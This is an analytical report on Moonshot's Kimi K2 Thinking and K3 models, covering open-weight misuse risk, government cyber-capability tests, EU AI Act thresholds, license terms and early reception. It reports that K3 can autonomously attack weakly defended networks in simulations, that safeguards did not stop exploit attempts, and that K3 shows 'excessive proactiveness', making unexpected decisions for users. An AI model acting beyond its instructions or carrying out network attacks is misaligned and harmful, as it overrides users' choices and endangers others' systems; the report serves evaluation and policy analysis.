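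The developer also can't take the weights back. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the company can block it the same day, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. By that estimate, defenders have about half a year after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before open models have it too.

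Open weights let outsiders run tests that a closed model doesn't allow. For example, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's later K3 both on the company's own service, with its filter active, and on another host that ran the official weights without a filter. Reasoning was on in the first setup and off in the second, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. Outside testing also mostly happens after release, when it can inform users but can't change the decision to publish the model.

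Open models can help defenders too. Moonshot argues that they let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

The strongest point in Moonshot's favor is that the risk K2 Thinking adds depends on what people could already do without it. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss, noting that other open-weight models already did about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Closed models aren't secure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, though safeguards were improving, and of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

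This argument works fairly well for K2 Thinking's hacking ability. The model beat gpt-oss on one of CAISI's two cyber tests and lost to it on the other, so it probably added little to what attackers could already download. Moonshot published nothing that would support the same conclusion for chemistry and biology. The argument also gets weaker when every developer uses it, because each release can add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Someone therefore has to measure how much each release adds.

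### Did any rule or pledge require more?

The main law to consider is the EU AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models have to run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. With the figures in *Kimi K2*, pretraining comes to:

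6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

Pretraining accounts for about 30% of the threshold. Post-training counts too, but it would have needed more than twice as much computation as pretraining to reach it. Moonshot hasn't published a figure for post-training, but that much seems unlikely. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Without a designation, the remaining duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and the Act exempts open-source models from part of the documentation. So the Act almost certainly didn't require Moonshot to run or publish safety tests for K2 Thinking.

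K3 is a closer case. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so pretraining alone would reach 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15.5 trillion used for K2.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Moonshot was not among them, though another Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was. China's AI industry adopted its own safety commitments in December 2024, but these are also voluntary and don't legally bind even the companies that signed.

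In October 2026, almost a year after K2 Thinking's release, China's government proposed export controls that address one of these risks. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

### K3: capable enough to attack weak networks

The most detailed government tests of a Moonshot model's safeguards were of K3, a different model with almost three times as many parameters as K2 Thinking. The results therefore can't supply the safety information missing from the 2025 release, but they are relevant to whether Moonshot's approach to safety had changed by July 2026.

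The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after K3's launch. The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

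| | K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks where the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

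K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights had not yet arrived, so the institutes presumably tested the hosted model with its protections in place. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so those scores don't show what an ordinary user could get the American models to do.

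The Decoder suggested that K3 may be relatively weak at hacking because of how it was trained. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which would contain little about attacks because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. This is speculative, but if it's right, Anthropic's safeguards partly explain why K3 was less dangerous.

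Moonshot's own documents for K3 were only slightly better on safety than those for K2 Thinking. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has no safety section. A footnote on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark reports refusals only for rival models. Safeguards interrupted Claude Fable 5 on 14 of 80 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 10. Moonshot included these numbers because refusals can lower a coding score.

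Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (2026) has a section on limitations, which K2 Thinking's release lacked. It warns that K3 may show "excessive proactiveness" by making unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous or a small problem comes up. Moonshot attributed this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, and recommended giving the model explicit limits. This disclosure of misaligned behavior is useful to developers, though Moonshot didn't say how often it happens or how serious the decisions can be.

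A bigger change came in October 2026 with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. Filtering suits open weights better than refusals do, because an attacker who gets the model to cooperate would still have to teach it the missing skill, which takes data and computing power.

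Moonshot also stated a limit for the first time in these releases. AsiaOne reported that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a loose limit if the frontier includes closed models. Companies can filter and monitor the use of closed models, so an open model just short of the frontier would satisfy Moonshot's rule and still give attackers abilities they couldn't previously use freely.

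## What does the license require, and how did outsiders react?

K2 Thinking's license lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free, but very large commercial products must display the model's name. That condition started a dispute over whether the model counts as open source. Reactions to the model itself were mostly positive, though few people described using it for serious work.

### The license text

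Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is the MIT License, a short and permissive license common in open-source software, with one sentence added. The MIT part lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the permission text. Moonshot provides the software "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability for damage.

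The sentence added to the license applies to commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative work and have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products and services must "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on their user interface. The license does not prohibit any use or charge a fee, regardless of user numbers or revenue.

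Suppose a startup runs K2 Thinking on its own servers as a legal research assistant, with 200,000 monthly users and $3 million in monthly revenue. Both figures are below the license's thresholds, so the startup doesn't have to mention Kimi in the product. It doesn't have to show the copyright notice either, because it doesn't give customers copies of the weights.

Suppose an accounting program with 2 million users and $25 million in monthly revenue adds the model. It has to display "Kimi K2" because its revenue passes the second threshold, even though it has only 2% of the users needed to reach the first. As worded, the thresholds apply to the product, not the company, so a giant corporation could use K2 Thinking in a small product without crediting it.

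### Is it open source?

In its release post, Moonshot AI called K2 Thinking "our best open-source thinking model". Many software developers reserve "open source" for licenses that meet the ten criteria of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition. On release day, Willison described the model as "not quite open source". Lambert, at Interconnects, found the display rule reasonable but reached the same conclusion.

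The details of the clause had already come up on an OSI mailing list in July 2025, when Moonshot first used it for K2. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked what the list's members thought of it. Badgeware is software whose license makes users display the maker's name or logo. Maffulli posted in a personal capacity and did not request a formal review, so the replies are individual opinions, not an OSI ruling.

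Kevin Fleming objected that the clause assumes the product has a user interface. The definition's tenth criterion rules out terms that depend on a particular technology or style of interface. A company that earns $25 million a month from a service that other programs call directly may have no screen to show the name on. Fleming thought Moonshot could fix this by limiting the rule to products that have an interface, but some cases would still be awkward. Rob Landley asked what would happen if a company turned its product into a software library with no interface, and a separate program that had one then used the library.

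Richard Fontana, of the software company Red Hat, also suspected that the license fails the definition. Fontana couldn't tell what it means for software to be "used for" a product, or whether "prominently display" requires a credit line or using Kimi K2 as the product's brand. Fontana was less sure that singling out big companies violates the definition. It forbids discrimination against groups, but some accepted licenses treat users differently. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, for example, gives noncommercial distributors an extra way to comply.

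Moming Duan asked whether a company that uses Kimi to clean a dataset, then trains its own model on that data, has "used" Kimi for the resulting product. Duan also asked what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the license allows sublicensing. A version of K2 Thinking with further training is presumably a derivative work, since it contains modified copies of the weights. The license doesn't mention outputs, and a separate model trained on K2 Thinking's answers would contain none of its weights.

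The objection about interfaces seems the strongest, because it follows from the definition's wording. But it matters little to most users, who are far below the thresholds. The vague terms matter more to a company near $20 million in monthly revenue, which would need legal advice or a clarification from Moonshot. Josh Berkus warned that the clause could also weaken Moonshot's control over its trademark, because it requires other companies to display the name.

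### Composer 2 and the missing name

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggested that the clause might be a response to American companies using Chinese models without disclosing it. Xu (2025), in *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, named Cursor, Airbnb and UiPath as users of Chinese models, and wrote that many startups admitted only in private that they used them too, because they wanted to avoid US-China politics.

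The best-known case is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In March 2026, it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn intercepted the editor's network traffic within hours and found that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving it out had been a mistake.

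Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name K2.5. Cursor chose it because it ran efficiently and did well on internal tests of coding knowledge, tracking a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained it further on a large, mostly code dataset and applied reinforcement learning in realistic coding sessions. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the total computation came from the Kimi base. However, the license has no exemption for derivatives that involve a lot of new training.

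K2.5's license has the same thresholds as K2 Thinking's but requires displaying the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor was valued at $29.3 billion, so it very likely earned more than $20 million a month. VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had met the display rule at launch. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *13 posts tagged “kimi”* (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Cursor had built on K2.5. It added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

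That statement doesn't settle whether Cursor broke the license. Moonshot owns the copyright and can offer the model on other terms, so the partnership may have waived the display rule. If it didn't, Moonshot chose not to enforce the rule publicly. Outsiders usually can't see which model a product uses when it runs on a company's own servers. The public learned about K2.5 because Fynn found the name Cursor had left exposed, not because of the display rule. The relationship continued, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 also started from K2.5.

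### What changed with K3

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 under a new license that no longer has "MIT" in its name. The main differences are:

| | K2 Thinking (2025) | K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Display rule | "Kimi K2" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | "Kimi K3" above the same thresholds |
| Selling access to the model | No agreement needed | Agreement needed if the company and its affiliates earn over $20 million in 12 months |
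| Stated exemptions | None | Internal use, and access through Moonshot or its certified partners |
| Compliance with the law | Not mentioned | Required |

The important change is in the second row. The K3 license defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A cloud company that rents out K3 qualifies, while a company that builds K3 into one feature of its own product doesn't. The $20 million threshold is also much lower than it looks, because it applies to the yearly revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue from unrelated business. The display rule uses the same figure for monthly revenue from one product, or $240 million a year. Interconnected's *Kimi’s tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and concludes that practically every company that hosts models for others will need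 a deal.

The exemptions also weaken the display rule. If Cursor built a new model on K3 and used it through a certified partner, it would not have to display the name. Moonshot seems to have decided that income from hosting matters more than credit.

This could make K3 easier for the US government to restrict. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected points out that a contract with Moonshot is more clearly a business transaction, and the government has established powers to block those, including sanctions. K2 Thinking avoids this problem because hosting it requires no contract.

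Moonshot also changed its terminology. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the company for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". Seven providers were already offering K3 through the model marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

### How close was it to the closed models?

Many early commenters thought open models had never been closer to the best closed ones. Lambert largely agreed, but he still put the gap in raw performance at four to six months or more. One reason he gave was that Chinese companies release their models faster, while Anthropic sometimes holds a finished model back for months. A new Chinese model therefore competes against American models that are older than their release dates suggest. Lambert also wondered how much the gap matters to users, who can't use unreleased models. METR's time horizon later suggested a larger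 gap of about nine months, but that measure compares released models on one kind of task.

Lambert saw K2 Thinking's long runs of tool calls as new only for open models, and in a footnote to his article he also credited gpt-oss with them.

He expected the model to put pressure on American companies' prices without threatening their position. He thought Chinese developers could win most of the attention, especially outside the US, but nowhere near most of the revenue. One reason is that American companies have internal tests for many common user behaviors, while Chinese companies had less such feedback to learn from. This is also a reason to expect K2 Thinking to do worse in everyday work than on benchmarks.

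### What early users reported

Users' reports were mixed. Several people praised the writing, and one of them, Rohit, noted that extended reasoning hadn't made it worse, as it had in other models. A user called Prinz, whose tests didn't involve mathematics or coding, found K2 Thinking clearly but modestly worse than GPT-5, and would have used it happily if nothing else were available. Teortaxes, who follows Chinese AI closely, called it slow and unpolished but a strong coding agent and a real alternative to the leading closed models. A reader of Interconnects asked the model why it is so hard to prove that ζ(5), the sum of 1/*n*⁵ over all positive integers, is irrational, and how one might try to prove it. The reader called the answer excellent, but thought the model was optimistic in giving its plan a 30–40% chance of working.

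Lech Mazur found that Kimi K2 Thinking got stuck in reasoning loops on many questions in a word-puzzle benchmark and never answered them. He got the same result on Moonshot's own website, so a faulty connection was not the cause. The developer of a companion app that gives the model 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of dense background found it useless for that purpose. One user saw few hallucinations, but another caught the model inventing sources in a research task. A third liked its explanations of type theory, a branch of logic, but found that its eloquence made mistakes harder to notice.

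These are a few self-selected reports from the first days, when Moonshot was the only host and its servers were reportedly overloaded. They can't show how often the model fails, but they are consistent with the complaints Lv reported from Moonshot's Reddit session, where users criticized the long waits and a gap between the model's rankings and their experience. Yang replied that absolute performance was the priority for now, and promised better token efficiency and consistency in later versions.

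Three days after release, an outside leaderboard listed K2 Thinking at 23.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which matches the score without tools in Moonshot's model card. The 44.9% that Moonshot advertised is higher because the model was allowed to use tools.

Kimi K2 Thinking drew surprisingly little discussion for a model that Artificial Analysis ranked second only to GPT-5. The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) reported that the launch post on X had 4.5 million views and that the model was the most popular on Hugging Face. Yet few people published detailed accounts of using it, and a month later CAISI reported far fewer downloads than for DeepSeek R1.

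### The $4.6 million figure

News of K2 Thinking spread partly because of a training cost that CNBC reported from a single unnamed source. CNBC said it couldn't verify the number, Yang called it unofficial, and Moonshot did not comment on it for the article in The Star. However, a launch announcement on Product Hunt, signed "Kimi Team", stated that the model was "trained for $4.6M". The same post called the license just "MIT", so its author may not have been careful with details.

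The number is plausible for one part of the work. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for each H800 chip, $4.6 million buys 2.3 million chip-hours. Pretraining K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so each chip would have needed to average:

3 × 10^24 / (2.3 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.6 × 10^14 operations per second

That is a little over a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is realistic for a large training run. But the base model would then use the whole budget, leaving nothing for the post-training that produced K2 Thinking. The figure would also exclude failed experiments and salaries. So $4.6 million could be accurate for a single training run, but it is a poor guide to what another company would spend to develop such a model from scratch.

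### A second "DeepSeek moment"?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, asked on X whether the release was "another DeepSeek moment". In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap R1 model shook confidence in America's lead in AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The comparison rested on price as well as performance. The Star reported that K2 Thinking cost a sixth to a tenth as much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. List prices for the models in Moonshot's comparison show a smaller difference. GPT-5 cost two to four times as much per token as K2 Thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much. K2 Thinking also used more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tests, which reduced the saving further.

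Investors were unmoved. Xu noted that Nvidia had no comparable fall and that Chinese technology stocks didn't jump. Even shares in Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, fell, which Xu attributed to disappointing online sales and weak consumer spending in China. The market reaction is weak evidence about the model's quality, because investors had already learned from R1 that a Chinese company could release a strong open-weight model at a low price. A second example would have moved markets less even if it was just as good.
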